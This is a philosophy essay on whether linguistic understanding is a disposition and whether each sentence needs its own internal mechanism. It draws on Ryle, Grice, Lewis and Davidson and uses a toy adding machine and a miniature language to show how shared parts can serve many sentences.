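# Attributing understanding from behaviour: the Ziff objection and whether each sentence needs its own mechanism

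## Understanding, dispositions and their internal basis

A person has linguistic understanding when she follows a remark rather than hearing only the sounds. In *A Plea for Understanding*, Longworth (2009) holds that the philosophy of language ultimately has to explain two things, linguistic understanding and what words and sentences mean, and he thinks philosophers have given less attention to understanding.

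People also have to judge understanding every day. A teacher who wonders whether a pupil has understood a sentence asks questions, listens to the answers and watches what the pupil does. People usually judge a toddler, or a language model (a computer program that produces text in reply to text), in the same way. One theory that fits this practice closely holds that to understand a sentence is to have a standing tendency to respond to it suitably. If the theory is right, the teacher is testing for understanding itself. The best-known difficulty for the theory comes from the number of sentences that a speaker understands. To see why the number should matter, one needs a clear idea of what such a tendency is and how it relates to what goes on inside the person who has it.

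### Two senses of "understand"

A sentence, as philosophers use the word here, is a pattern of words that many people can produce on many occasions. An utterance is one production of it, by one speaker at one time. If Ana says "The dog is under the table" in Lisbon and Ben says it in Leeds, they produce two utterances of a single sentence, about two different dogs, and Ana may be right while Ben is wrong. The sentence has the same standing meaning both times, but what each speaker said depends on which dog and which table they were talking about.

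The verb "understand" has a matching double use. The British philosopher Michael Dummett, whom Longworth quotes, called the two senses "dispositional" and "occurrent". In the dispositional sense, Ana understands the sentence even when she is asleep or thinking about her taxes. In the occurrent sense, she understands Ben's remark when she takes it in as he makes it. Dummett argued that we also need the occurrent sense because words such as "here" pick out different places on different occasions, and because a hearer can take an ambiguous sentence in one way or another. He also pointed out that someone can be baffled by a sentence on first hearing, because she has missed its structure, and then understand it on reflection.

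Longworth gives the example "He is too intelligent to expect us to beat." Most people can't make sense of it at first, but after a moment they see that it means something like "he is so intelligent that nobody should expect us to beat him". They work this out with no new information about English, so they presumably had the ability all along and were failing to exercise it. A hearer who understands the sentence may still not know who "he" is, and so not grasp what the speaker said. Longworth therefore distinguishes four conditions where Dummett had two: a lasting ability and its exercise on an occasion, each of which can concern either the sentence or the particular utterance.

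Ordinary grammar gives some support to treating lasting understanding as a tendency. Place (1999), in *Ryle's Behaviorism*, recalls Ludwig Wittgenstein's observation that a person can say "Since yesterday I have understood this word" but cannot sensibly claim to have been understanding it continuously. We can ask how long someone swam without a break, because swimming is an activity, but understanding a word is more like being able to swim.

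### What a disposition is

A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. The standard example is a brittle glass, which would break if something struck it. Ryle (1949) stressed in *The Concept of Mind* that a glass can be brittle without ever breaking. To call it brittle is to say what would happen if it were struck.

The simplest precise definition of a disposition is a conditional: a thing is disposed to do M in circumstances C if, and only if, it would do M if C came about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes several apparent counterexamples. A glass wrapped in packing material would not break if struck, though most people would still call it fragile. In an example from the philosopher David Lewis, a man who hates styrofoam tears apart any styrofoam dish he hears being struck. Such a dish would break if struck, but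 it is not fragile.

Both cases have counterparts in language. A spy who pretends to know no Russian understands the guards perfectly but doesn't show it. A guest whose friend whispers translations in his ear responds as if he understood his hosts, though he understands none of what they say.

Philosophers disagree about how to repair the rule. Some defend it as it stands and say that the wrapped glass has only the narrower disposition to break when struck without its packing. Lewis proposed that the thing must have some internal property that, if the thing kept it long enough, would combine with the blow to cause the breaking. He was addressing a different sort of trick case, in which a device changes the object at the moment of the test, and critics say that his proposal does not deal with the packing or the styrofoam. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman suggested instead that a thing has the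 disposition if it would respond in a suitable proportion of the possible cases. That version suits understanding rather well, since people who understand a sentence also mishear it, daydream through it or choose to ignore it. But nobody has a good way to measure proportions among infinitely many possible cases, so a lot depends on what counts as "suitable".

### Dispositions with many outlets

Brittleness shows itself in more or less one way. Ryle called such dispositions "single-track" and warned against taking them as a model for the mind. Even hardness shows itself in several ways, since a hard object resists pressure, makes a sharp sound when struck, and hurts anyone who walks into it. People's dispositions show themselves in ways that have no clear limit. Ryle noted that Jane Austen had to put the heroine of *Pride and Prejudice* in many different situations to show what kind of pride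 she has, because that pride does not consist in any one type of action.

Ryle thought that philosophers who forget this look for a single inner event that a belief must produce. They imagine that a man who believes the earth is round must from time to time assert it to himself with a feeling of confidence. But we would not say he believed it just because he did this, if nothing else he thought or did agreed with it. Ryle's skater swears that the ice will hold but keeps to the edge of the pond, and his skating is better evidence of what he thinks than his words are.

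Later in *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle applied the same treatment to understanding, which he counted as part of knowing how to do things. Someone who knows how to tie a clove hitch can tie one, teach it, spot another person's mistake, and work out why a knot failed. She uses the same competence to follow what someone else is doing. On this view, a listener who follows a sentence draws on much the same knowledge as the speaker who produced it.

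### One sentence worked through

Suppose that Mara is at home and her brother calls out, "The dog is under the table." If she understands him, a great many statements about what she would do are true of her. Among them are these:

- If a visitor asked where the dog was, she would say that it was under the table, or beneath it, or point.
- If she could see the dog in the garden, she would tell her brother that he was wrong.
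- She would conclude that there is an animal under the table and that the dog is not on top of it. Knowing that the table is in the kitchen, she would conclude that the dog is in the kitchen.
- If she wanted to take the dog for a walk, she would go to the table and bend down.
- If she were sitting at the table, she would be careful where she put her feet.
- If someone showed her four drawings of dogs and tables, she would pick the one that matched.
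- If she looked and found a cat, she would be surprised.

The model for such a list is Ryle's description of a man who believes that the ice is dangerously thin, and who warns others, skates warily, draws conclusions and shudders. But Ryle was describing belief, and Mara can understand her brother without believing him. If she thinks he is joking, she will not bend down, even though she understands him. So the dispositions that make up understanding have to include what she would do if she took the remark to be true, what she would do if she took it to be false, and how she would find out whether it was true.

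Nearly every item also depends on something else in her mind. She bends down only if she wants the dog. Ryle himself wrote that the person who knows the ice is thin will act accordingly if he "also cares" whether it is. A critic can fairly object that we can never eliminate these conditions about wanting and believing, so no list of pure behaviour will be equivalent to a state of mind. That objection is serious for anyone who hopes to define the whole mind in terms of behaviour. It is less serious for the more modest claim that understanding a sentence, in a person who already has beliefs and wants, is a disposition to use the sentence in light of them.

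The modest claim, which is the one that matters here, is that a person understands a sentence if and only if she has enough of the dispositions in an open-ended family like Mara's. No single disposition is necessary, since a person who cannot speak or move may understand every word. No single disposition is sufficient either, because an animal could learn to look under the table at the sound of the word "table".

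In *Two Theories of Meaning*, Place defended a related view that starts from meaning. He held that the meaning of an expression is primarily a disposition, shared by competent speakers, to apply certain criteria when deciding whether the expression fits what is in front of them. Speakers may be unable to state these criteria. He contrasted this with theories on which the meaning of "dog" is just the class of actual dogs. Mara has met only a few hundred dogs, but if she knows the word, she has the ability to apply it to dogs nobody has encountered, including those not yet born.

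### The basis of a disposition

The basis of a disposition is the internal structure that gives a thing that disposition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elizabeth Prior, Robert Pargetter and Frank Jackson define it more exactly as the property, or group of properties, that together with the triggering event is causally sufficient for the response. When a fragile glass breaks, the triggering event is the blow, and the basis of its fragility lies in how its molecules hold together.

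Two things can share a disposition but differ in its basis. Some objects are fragile because their atoms are arranged irregularly, others because the bonds between their molecules are weak, and both kinds would shatter if dropped. Knowing that an object is fragile tells us how to handle it but very little about its internal structure. In principle, the same could be true of understanding. Two speakers might be disposed to respond in the same way to "The dog is under the table" because of quite different internal arrangements.

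Philosophers still disagree about whether a disposition is identical to its basis. David Armstrong held that fragility is a certain microstructure, much as lightning turned out to be an electrical discharge. Prior, Pargetter and Jackson replied that if fragility has several different bases, it cannot be identical to each of them, since they are not identical to one another. One compromise is to identify a particular glass's fragility with its structure and make no claim about fragility in general, but Paterson (2021) argues in *Dispositions and Token Identity* that the problem of multiple bases also arises for individual cases.

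Place took the basis to be a cause of the disposition. The sharpness of a knife depends on the fineness of its edge and the hardness and rigidity of its blade. Each of these can change independently, which makes it hard to identify sharpness with the structure. Place used a similar case, the electrical resistance of a wire, to draw a conclusion about evidence. One can estimate resistance from the wire's material, length and thickness, or by measuring the current through it. Place argued that if the two estimates disagree, the one from the current should be trusted over the other, because it is based on the disposition at work and the other only on the disposition's causes.

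Applied to understanding, this would make a person's responses better evidence than any brain scan. But the comparison overstates how much an observer can learn about a person. Measuring the current gives a single quantity, whereas a conversation with Mara samples only a few of the indefinitely many things she is disposed to do.

Ryle had little interest in the internal basis of dispositions. Dennett (2002), in *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind*, explains this attitude using the example of a bank balance. Having money in an account means that the bank is disposed to honour cheques up to a certain sum, release cash from its machines, levy certain charges and so on. How the bank keeps track of this is a question about "wires and pulleys", and a customer can know her balance without asking it.

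According to Place, there is oral testimony that Ryle agreed with his colleague Henry Price that some mental dispositions might have no basis. Peter Geach objected that a physicist would lose patience with anyone who told him not to look for an actual difference between a magnetised and an unmagnetised piece of iron. Place defended Ryle by arguing that Ryle was explaining what statements about dispositions mean, and that what makes them true is a matter for science. That seems right, but it doesn't settle whether there must be such a difference. If Mara would respond suitably to a sentence and a newcomer to English would not, some difference between them presumably accounts for it.

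### Sentences nobody has met before

The question is harder because Mara can use and understand so many sentences. She has probably never come across "The dentist's parrot is under the ironing board", yet she understands it at once. This capacity to use and understand sentences one has never met before is called productivity. Ryle came close to this point when he remarked that a person who argues intelligently is mostly constructing an argument that nobody has constructed before, and so cannot be relying on habit.

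The usual explanation is that a speaker learns a vocabulary and a grammar, the ways in which words combine. Grammar is why "The dog is under the table" and "The table is under the dog" describe different scenes even though they contain the same words. Few speakers can state the grammar they use. Ryle observed that children pick up its elementary rules through practice and correction, and that a foreign scholar may master the theory of English grammar and still speak worse English than a child.

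With twenty nouns, five prepositions such as "under" and "behind", and the words "the" and "is", a speaker can form 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 sentences of the pattern "The … is … the …". All of them are intelligible, though many are silly. If the speaker can also add "that is beside the door" to any noun, then add a similar clause to "door", and so on, there is no longest sentence. According to the dispositional theory, each of these sentences has its own family of dispositions, and most speakers never exercise more than a tiny fraction of these dispositions.

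An observer sees only a small fraction of the performances a person is capable of, and Ryle knew that a single performance proves little. His examples include a parrot that squawks "Socrates is mortal" just after someone has stated the premises, and a drunk who stumbles on the one chess move that wrecks his opponent's plan. Ryle's solution was to look at more performances of more kinds. One bull's-eye may be luck, but a soldier who also hits the target when the wind picks up, and can tell his neighbour how to allow for it, is a marksman. Ryle was confident that a modest but varied collection of such evidence generally settles whether someone has the skill "beyond reasonable doubt".

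Behaviour is generally enough to show whether soldiers and chess players understand. But the people judging them already know a good deal about them, including that they are human beings who learned their skills in the ordinary way. Without that background knowledge, an observer has only a finite record of what someone or something said and did in reply to some of the sentences it might have met. What does such a record show about whether that person or thing understands?

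## Ziff's objection and the number of sentences

If understanding a sentence is a disposition to respond to it suitably, then a speaker who understands an enormous number of sentences has an enormous number of dispositions. If each of these has its own basis, her brain must contain an enormous number of separate structures. That seems impossible, so understanding must apparently be something else.

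One name for this difficulty is "the Ziff objection", after the American philosopher Paul Ziff (1920–2003), but the name is not standard and may mislead. Ziff wrote a good deal about new sentences and how people understand speech. However, Alston (1962) in *Ziff's Semantic Analysis* and Lycan in *Psychological theories* discuss his work without crediting him with this argument. Some of his own views also give reasons to reject it. It is safest to treat the argument as a reconstruction based on themes from his work.

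### What Ziff held

In *Semantic Analysis* (1960), his main book on language, Ziff looked for the meanings of words in patterns of speech. He started from whole sentences and asked what generally goes along with them. When somebody says "Pass the salt", for instance, there is usually salt nearby. He called such patterns regularities and was interested in those of the form "If someone utters this sentence, then generally such-and-such is the case." The word "generally" allows for jokes, lies and mistakes. Alston suspected that regularities appealed to Ziff because patient observers can check them, which would make claims about meaning testable.

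Many regularities, however, have nothing to do with meaning. In one of Ziff's examples, when someone says "The cat is on the mat", a discussion of philosophy or grammar is generally under way. He used the Principle of Composition to exclude such cases. Roughly, if two sentences are similar, the conditions that go with them should be similar in a corresponding way. "The dog is on the mat" goes with a dog being on a mat. "The cat is on the mat" differs by one word, so it should go with a cat being on a mat, even if people hardly ever say it when a cat is present. Ziff called such a pairing a projection. It describes what would generally be the case if people used the sentence mainly for its primary purpose.

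The same principle extends to sentences that nobody has said before, so it fits the productivity of language. Alston thought it was plausible for this reason. The philosopher Hilary Putnam later credited Ziff with the picture of meanings as a recursive system, in which speakers repeatedly apply a limited set of rules to get an unlimited range of results.

Alston also found gaps in the theory. The Principle of Composition requires "The cat is on the mat" to go with something of the form "some A is on some B", but "some rabbit is on some mat" has that form too. The obvious way to exclude the rabbit is to look at other sentences that contain "cat", but Alston could not see how Ziff's notion of structural similarity would make them relevant.

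Alston had a more serious complaint about Ziff's treatment of words. Ziff hoped to find the meaning of "tiger" by swapping it for other words and seeing what changed. Replacing "That is a lion" with "That is a tiger" adds the condition that the animal is striped. But if we replace "I want a lion" with "I want a tiger", nothing striped need be present, and the speaker only has to want something striped. Alston concluded that Ziff had not found a common condition. A word presumably contributes something to every sentence that contains it, but that contribution need not be a constant feature of the situations in which people speak.

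In *Understanding Understanding* (1972), Ziff treated understanding as a kind of processing, in which a hearer analyses what she hears and puts the results together. In Dummett's terms this sounds like an account of occurrent understanding, and one could accept it while holding that lasting understanding is a disposition. Ziff was also not a straightforward opponent of behavioural theories. He criticised two bad arguments against them in "About Behaviorism", and in another paper he treated the question of whether other people have minds as a search for the best explanatory hypothesis.

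### The argument in five premises

The argument runs as follows:

1. A speaker understands a vast, perhaps unlimited, number of sentences.
2. To understand a sentence is to have a disposition towards it.
3. Different sentences call for different dispositions.
4. Each disposition needs its own internal structure.
5. A finite system cannot hold that many separate structures.

The first three premises imply that a speaker has a vast number of different dispositions. Premise 4 implies that she also has a vast number of different internal structures, and premise 5 implies that she can't. Since speakers are finite and do understand all those sentences, at least one of the premises is false. A critic of the dispositional theory rejects premise 2 and concludes that understanding is not a disposition. A defender can reject premise 4 instead, arguing that words and grammar let one structure serve many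 sentences.

The five premises don't imply that we cannot infer understanding from behaviour. A rash is not measles, but a doctor can diagnose measles from a rash. Similarly, a speaker's responses could be excellent evidence of her understanding even if her understanding were not a disposition to produce them. To reach the sceptical conclusion, a critic needs a further premise, such as that something could respond suitably to every sentence we try and still understand none of them.

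### How many sentences does a speaker understand?

Philosophers and linguists have often said that English has infinitely many sentences. They usually argue that we can keep adding clauses to a sentence such as "This is the cat that caught the rat", and that no one can point to the clause that makes it stop being English.

*Semantics and the Number of English Sentences* (1979) rejects this argument, because the lack of a clear cutoff does not show that the series goes on for ever. Nobody can name the exact weight at which a suitcase becomes too heavy for Ana to lift, but that doesn't mean she can lift a suitcase of any weight. The paper suggests that the sentences of English may form a "fuzzy set", a collection that things can belong to in varying degrees. "This is the cat that caught the rat" belongs completely, while a string of ten thousand such clauses might belong only slightly, or not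 at all.

The paper also argues that the case for positing infinitely many structures depends on a theory's purpose. A theory of the formal relations between sentences may have good reason to posit them, much as arithmetic does to posit numbers that nobody will ever write down. A theory of human understanding probably has no such reason. Creativity in language does not require infinity either. A pack of cards has a finite number of possible orders, but a well-shuffled pack is almost certainly in an order that nobody has seen before.

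Premise 1 concerns what people understand, so the doubts about infinity apply to it directly. No one could live long enough to hear a sentence with ten billion clauses. A believer in infinity may reply that a speaker would understand it if she had enough time and memory. But that describes what she would do if she were a very different sort of creature, and it's hard to see why it should count as a disposition she has now. The dispositional theory most naturally implies that she understands sentences only up to some vague limit of length and complexity.

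The number of sentences below that limit is still huge. Take the small vocabulary of twenty nouns and five prepositions, which gave 2,000 sentences such as "The dog is under the table". Now let the speaker add clauses like "that is beside the door" to the end. Each clause brings a choice of five prepositions and twenty nouns, so it multiplies the number of sentences by 100. For sentences with *n* nouns, the total is 20 × 100ⁿ⁻¹. When *n* is five, the sentences are twenty-one words long:

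"The dog is under the table that is beside the door that is behind the chair that is near the bed."

The sentence is tedious but not hard to understand, and there are two billion like it, even with only twenty nouns, no adjectives, and no verb except "is". A listener who heard one every second, day and night, would need more than sixty years to hear them all. Adding one more clause gives two hundred billion sentences, which would take her more than six thousand years.

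The argument therefore does not need infinitely many sentences, but premise 5 is harder to establish without them. A finite brain obviously cannot hold infinitely many separate structures if each has a minimum size. If the number is merely enormous, premise 5 becomes a factual claim about how much a brain can store, and it needs estimates to support it.

But the critic can also ask where all these structures came from. A speaker did not get them by encountering the sentences, since she has encountered only a tiny fraction of those she understands. Nor is it plausible that she inherited a special structure for "The dentist's parrot is under the ironing board". This objection needs only one new sentence, and it would remain even if brains had room for all the structures. I therefore think the novelty of the sentences is a bigger problem than their number.

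### One disposition or many?

Premise 2 is the dispositional theory itself. Alston criticised theories of this general kind because nobody had managed to say what response the word "grass" regularly evokes in a hearer. A defender can reply that there need not be a single response, since the dispositions that make up Mara's understanding of "The dog is under the table" form an open-ended family. But the defender must then say which dispositions belong to it.

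Specifying which dispositions belong to the family is harder than it sounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* gives the example "He has not been convicted of a crime yet." Many people who heard this would suspect the man of something. The British philosopher Paul Grice held that such suggestions are not part of what a sentence means, and a hearer who took the sentence at face value would still understand it. So the family includes a disposition to deny that the man has a conviction, but not a disposition to become suspicious. We can't easily explain why without relying on what we already know the sentence to mean. This counts against premise 2 as a definition of understanding for people who don't yet have the idea of meaning, but it does not show that the premise is false.

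It is also unclear how to count dispositions. Suppose a glass would break if a hammer, a brick or a golf ball hit it. We could credit the glass with one disposition or with three, and nothing about the glass seems to settle which is right. Similarly, we could treat Mara's understanding of English as one disposition that she can show in a great many ways, or credit her with a separate disposition for each sentence.

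If Mara has only one disposition, the argument seems to fail, because there is no longer a vast number of dispositions to accommodate. But the critic can restate it without counting dispositions. Mara would respond suitably to the sentence about the dentist's parrot, and also to a sentence about the plumber's umbrella, and something about her has to account for each of these facts. If she instead has a separate disposition for every sentence, having a disposition takes so little that it's no longer obvious why each should need its own structure. Either way, the argument depends mostly on premise 4.

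Premise 3 has exceptions. A person who understands both "The dog is under the table" and "The table is above the dog" will respond to them in much the same way. But exceptions like this do little to reduce the total. Even if the two billion sentences came in groups of a hundred, and a person responded in the same way to every sentence in a group, there would still be twenty million groups.

A more interesting doubt concerns sentences that seem to call for no response, such as Ziff's examples "George K. crossed the Hudson at 2 A.M. on October 20, 1943" and "George K. crossed the Missouri at 3 A.M. on October 30, 1945". Ziff pointed out that his regularities could not handle these sentences. A regularity has to generally hold when people utter the sentence, but it must be possible for it to fail on some of those occasions. George either crossed the Hudson that night or he did not, regardless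 of when people utter the sentence. A dispositional theory does better because it includes what a hearer would say and conclude. Most people would do nothing different after hearing one sentence rather than the other, but they would answer differently if asked which river George had crossed.

But those answers are themselves sentences, and they show understanding only if the hearer understands them too. Premise 3 is therefore mostly true, but the dispositions that go with different sentences are not independent. Someone who lacked all the dispositions for "Rivers contain water" would probably lack some of those for the sentence about the Hudson.

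### Sentences that nobody uses

Theories that explain a sentence's meaning by what people do with it face a related difficulty. People have never used most English sentences, so it is unclear how use could give those sentences their meanings.

Grice's theory is the best-known case. He began with what a speaker means on a particular occasion. When Mara's brother calls out that the dog is under the table, he intends her to believe it and to recognise that he intends this, and he intends her recognition to be part of her reason for believing him. Grice later revised these conditions in response to counterexamples, but the basic idea was that a speaker's meaning depends on such intentions. He hoped to explain what sentences mean in terms of what speakers mean by them.

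Ziff attacked the theory in *On H. P. Grice's Account of Meaning* (1967). In one example, which Lycan quotes, a man shouts "Gleeg gleeg gleeg!" to make people believe that it is snowing in Tibet, and expects them to recognise his intention. Lycan grants that the man did mean, in his deranged way, that it was snowing in Tibet. But if speakers can mean anything by any noise, what they mean puts very little constraint on what sentences mean.

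Grice's definition of meaning for a group partly answers this objection. As Neale (1992) presents it in *Paul Grice and the Philosophy of Language*, an expression means that *p* in a group if at least some members have a procedure of uttering it when they mean that *p*, and they keep the procedure only on the assumption that others in the group have it or have had it. No one else in the community of the man in Ziff's example has his procedure, so "Gleeg gleeg gleeg!" has no meaning there, whatever he meant by it.

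This works well enough for a whistle or a beckoning gesture, which people use again and again, but it doesn't obviously work for a sentence that no one has ever uttered. Lycan, who credits the point to the philosopher Mark Platts, considers the reply that the meaning of such a sentence is what speakers *would* have meant by it. He objects that speakers would never have uttered many of these sentences, and that our only guide to what they would have meant by the others is what we know those sentences to mean. Even a first use may not help, because the speaker may be using the sentence as a metaphor.

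Grice answered with what he called a "resultant procedure". Lycan finds the passage obscure but takes it to mean that speakers have procedures for words and other parts of sentences, which combine into procedures for whole sentences. An English speaker has a procedure for using "parrot" to talk about parrots, another for "ironing board", and another for putting two such phrases on either side of "is under". Together these give her a resultant procedure for saying that a parrot is under an ironing board, which she has even if she never carries it out.

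Lycan thinks that Grice had to say something like this, but that doing so conceded the argument to a rival theory of meaning, because once words and grammar determine what a sentence means, speakers' intentions explain little about sentence meaning. Neale disagrees. He says that Grice never denied that a sentence's meaning depends on its words and their arrangement, and that Grice's definition of what a speaker *says* explicitly requires it. Grice wanted to explain why words and sentences have any meaning at all, not how a hearer works out the meaning of a particular sentence.

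Neale's defence seems right, but it leaves Grice with a problem about the order of explanation. According to Neale, Grice meant to explain the meanings of words in terms of the meanings of complete utterances. But resultant procedures explain the meanings of complete utterances in terms of words. The way to avoid this circle is to hold that words get their meanings from the sentences people use, and then give meaning to sentences that haven't been used.

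The same gap appears in theories based on convention. David Lewis defined a convention as, roughly, a regularity that people keep up because they all know that it has held in the past and it helps them to coordinate. If I have always waited for you to redial when our telephone calls dropped, we both have reason to do the same next time. *The Meaning-Nominalist Strategy* (Bennett 1973) combined this idea with Grice's. Convention was supposed to supply what a sentence needs, beyond what people usually mean by it, to have a meaning in their language. Most philosophers, with Ziff named by Bennett as an exception, think something more is needed because misusing a sentence is a mistake and not just a departure from what is usual.

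One of Bennett's formulas, borrowed from Stephen Schiffer, has three clauses. A sentence means that *p* in a person's speech if he has uttered it in the past only when he meant that *p*, if he and his hearers mutually know this, and if their knowledge of it is why he goes on meaning that *p* and they go on understanding him. If he has never uttered the sentence, it is trivially true that he has uttered it only when he meant that the parrot is under the ironing board, and equally true that he has uttered it only when he meant that snow is white. The first clause therefore doesn't distinguish one meaning from another, and there is no past practice for the other two clauses to build on. This is not a mistake on Bennett's part, because he deliberately left word meaning aside, but it shows why a theory of whole sentences is not enough.

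Lewis ran into the problem in his own later theory, on which a population uses a language if its members have a convention of being truthful in that language and of trusting one another to be so. John Hawthorne objected that this does not settle the meanings of unused sentences. A language could be exactly like English, except that every sentence of more than a million words means that snow is white. English speakers have been just as truthful in that language as in English, because they never utter the sentences on which the two differ. Asking whether they would trust somebody who did utter one does not help because, as Lewis observed, they would be more likely to think that he was trying to win a bet or set a record.

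Lewis replied that use fixes the meanings of the sentences people actually use, that these meanings pick out a grammar, and that the grammar fixes the meanings of all the other sentences. But many grammars agree about the used sentences and disagree about the rest, including the one with a special rule for sentences of over a million words. Lewis answered that some grammars are "straight" and others "bent", and that only the straight ones count. Brian Loar and Schiffer explored a more psychological answer, roughly that the right grammar is the one speakers' minds employ when they produce and understand the sentences they use.

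These answers could give different results. Suppose that, because of a quirk of the brain, the members of a certain tribe would take any sentence of more than forty words as a joke, although none of them has ever uttered one that long. A linguist who relied on their actual speech would choose a straight grammar and expect them to take a sentence of forty-one words literally. A linguist who could examine the mechanism would expect them to take it as a joke. Perhaps the straight grammar is still the right account of what the sentences mean in their language. But if we are asking what the speakers understand, and understanding is a disposition, the mechanism matters more because it determines how they would respond. And if the mechanism contains a grammar that speakers use for one sentence after another, premise 4 is doubtful.

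## How a few shared parts can serve many sentences

The fourth premise of the argument was that each disposition needs its own internal structure. This sounds plausible for dispositions that belong to different things, such as the brittleness of a glass and the sharpness of a knife, but much less plausible when many dispositions belong to one thing. For example, a simple calculator's display can show ten digits with seven short bars. All seven light up for an 8, the two on the right for a 1, and those two and the top bar for a 7. The display has a disposition for each digit key, but it uses every bar for several digits.

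### Standing parts and passing states

Premise 4 conflates two claims. One is that a system that responds differently to two sentences must be in different states while it processes them. That is hard to deny, unless the system responds at random. If everything inside Mara were the same after she heard "The dog is under the table" as after she heard "The table is under the dog", nothing in her could explain why she bent down in one case and stared at her brother in the other.

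The other claim, that she must have a lasting component reserved for each sentence, doesn't follow. The bars in the calculator's display are lasting components, present even when the calculator is off, but the pattern of lit bars that makes a 7 is a temporary state that ends when someone presses another key. A few lasting components allow a great many temporary states. Seven bars that can each be on or off have 2⁷ = 128 possible patterns, and thirty-one bars would have more than two billion.

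For a sentence *s*, let *P(s)* be the set of standing parts whose removal would spoil the system's response to *s*. In the calculator, the set for 1 contains two bars, and the set for 7 contains the same two and one more. The sets differ but overlap, and the set for 1 contains nothing that the set for 7 lacks. Premise 4 requires every sentence to have at least one part that is in no other sentence's set. A system can respond differently to different sentences without meeting this requirement.

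This definition is rough. The battery belongs to every set, so overlap means little unless we ignore parts whose removal would stop the system from doing anything. And if a system has two copies of some part, removing just one may have no effect, so neither copy will appear in any set. But the definition is good enough for the next two examples, where we can stipulate what the parts are.

### An adding machine

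There are 10⁸ whole numbers of up to eight digits, including zero, so a machine that adds any two of them must handle 10¹⁶ pairs, counting 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 separately. One way to build it is to store an answer for every pair, but someone typing in one answer per second would need more than 300 million years to finish.

The machine could instead use the method that children learn at school. It would need a table with a row for each combination of a top digit, a bottom digit and a carry from the previous column. There are ten top digits, ten bottom digits and two carries (0 or 1), so the table has 200 rows. Each row contains the digit to write down and the carry for the next column.

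To add 27,594,618 and 41,837,205, the machine starts at the right with 8, 5 and no carry. The row for that combination contains a 3 to write down and a 1 to carry. The next column has 1, 0 and the carried 1, and its row contains a 2 and no carry. After eight columns the machine has the answer, 69,431,823.

Suppose we delete the row for 8, 5 and no carry. The machine can no longer do this sum, 18 + 15, or any other sum that uses that row. It loses about one sum in twenty-two, or roughly 450 trillion sums. If the machine instead had a separate entry for every pair of numbers, it would lose exactly one sum when we deleted an entry.

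Two different sums can even depend on exactly the same standing parts. The machine uses the same rows for 12 + 34 as for 21 + 43, but the answers are 46 and 64. It uses the rows in a different order, which is a difference in its passing states. So premise 4 fails even if we weaken it to say only that different dispositions need different sets of standing parts.

Besides the table, the machine needs something that makes it start at the right, move left one column at a time and stop when the digits run out. It also needs room to hold the digits and the carry. With a little more room, it could add nine-digit numbers, and so a hundred times as many pairs, using the same 200 rows.

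### A very small language

The same thing can happen with sentences. Take a language with five expressions: "Ann", "Bob", "the mother of", "sleeps" and "sings". It has two rules:

- Phrase rule: "the mother of" followed by a phrase for a person makes another phrase for a person. "Ann" and "Bob" are phrases for people to begin with.
- Sentence rule: a phrase for a person followed by "sleeps" or "sings" makes a sentence.

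If a sentence can contain "the mother of" at most *k* times, each name gives *k* + 1 phrases, because "the mother of" can occur anywhere from 0 to *k* times. With two names there are 2(*k* + 1) phrases, and with two verbs there are 4(*k* + 1) sentences. When *k* is 10, there are 44 sentences. If *k* has no limit, neither does the number of sentences.

So far the rules determine only which strings of words are sentences. A system that understands the sentences also needs to work out whom they are about. Ludwig (2011), in *Donald Davidson*, explains how to do this with a similar fragment of French, adapted from an example by the American philosopher Donald Davidson. For our language, we start with the facts that "Ann" refers to Ann and "Bob" refers to Bob, then add the rule that "the mother of" followed by any phrase refers to the mother of whoever that phrase refers to. Applying this rule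 twice shows that "the mother of the mother of Ann" refers to Ann's maternal grandmother. A sentence made of such a phrase and "sings" is true if the phrase refers to someone who sings.

If a system has one standing part for each word or phrase and one for each rule, the sets for some of its sentences look like this:

| Sentence | Standing parts whose removal would spoil the response |
|---|---|
| Ann sleeps | "Ann", "sleeps", sentence rule |
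| Bob sleeps | "Bob", "sleeps", sentence rule |
| The mother of Ann sleeps | "Ann", "the mother of", "sleeps", phrase rule, sentence rule |
| The mother of the mother of Ann sleeps | "Ann", "the mother of", "sleeps", phrase rule, sentence rule |

The last two sentences are about different women, but their sets are the same. The language has only eight different sets, however long its sentences get, because a sentence's set depends only on which name it contains, which verb it contains, and whether "the mother of" occurs in it at all. The number of times "the mother of" occurs affects only the passing states.

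A system built from shared parts that loses one part loses every sentence that uses it. Of the 44 sentences, it would lose 22 without "Bob" and 40 without "the mother of", keeping only the four shortest. A system with 44 separate entries could give the same answers as long as both were intact. The British philosopher Gareth Evans used a language of a hundred sentences to ask what would make it true that a speaker relies on shared parts rather than a separate entry for each sentence.

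The rules are as necessary as the words. Ludwig illustrates this with the sentence "Theaetetus flies". If we say only that "Theaetetus" stands for a man and "flies" for the property of flying, we have a list of two things, and a list is neither true nor false. Adding that putting the words together stands for the relation between a thing and a property it has only makes the list longer. We need a rule about what follows when someone combines the words, and a system that understands the sentence needs something that does the combining. A defender of the dispositional theory therefore can't answer premise 4 just by pointing out that speakers have a vocabulary.

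### Davidson on learnable languages

These examples show that parts *can* be shared. Davidson argued in "Theories of Meaning and Learnable Languages" (1965) that something of the sort *must* happen in a language people can learn.

Davidson called an expression a semantic primitive if nobody can work out its meaning from the meanings of other expressions. If a language had infinitely many primitives, there would always be some that a learner did not understand, however many she mastered. So a language that people can learn in full must have a finite number of primitives, and the meanings of all its other expressions must depend on them. Davidson used this requirement to test theories of meaning. A theory that treats every quotation as a new name with no meaningful structure fails this test, because a learner would have to learn each quotation separately and there is no end to the things one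 can quote.

Pagin (2019), in *Compositionality in Davidson's Early Work*, quotes the assumptions that Davidson thought the argument depended on: people do not suddenly become able to intuit the meanings of sentences without any rule, each new word or rule takes some time to learn, and people die. Pagin notes that the second assumption needs tightening. Each word must take some fixed minimum time, because if the first took an hour to learn, the next half an hour, the next a quarter of an hour and so on, a learner could master infinitely many words in two hours.

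Pagin's more serious worry is that the argument assumes the language has infinitely many sentences with different meanings, which nobody can observe. Having infinitely many sentences would not be enough. If every sentence with an even number of letters meant one thing and every sentence with an odd number meant another, an infinite language would be very easy to learn. Pagin concludes that the argument begs the question if it is meant to show that meanings depend on words and grammar. He thinks Davidson took that dependence for granted and was arguing only that a theory of meaning ought to display it.

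Premise 4 doesn't require infinitely many sentences, and Pagin mentions that a huge finite number might serve as well. Nobody could learn the two billion sentences about dogs, tables and doors one at a time. Yet people who know the twenty-eight words in them understand practically any of these sentences on first hearing.

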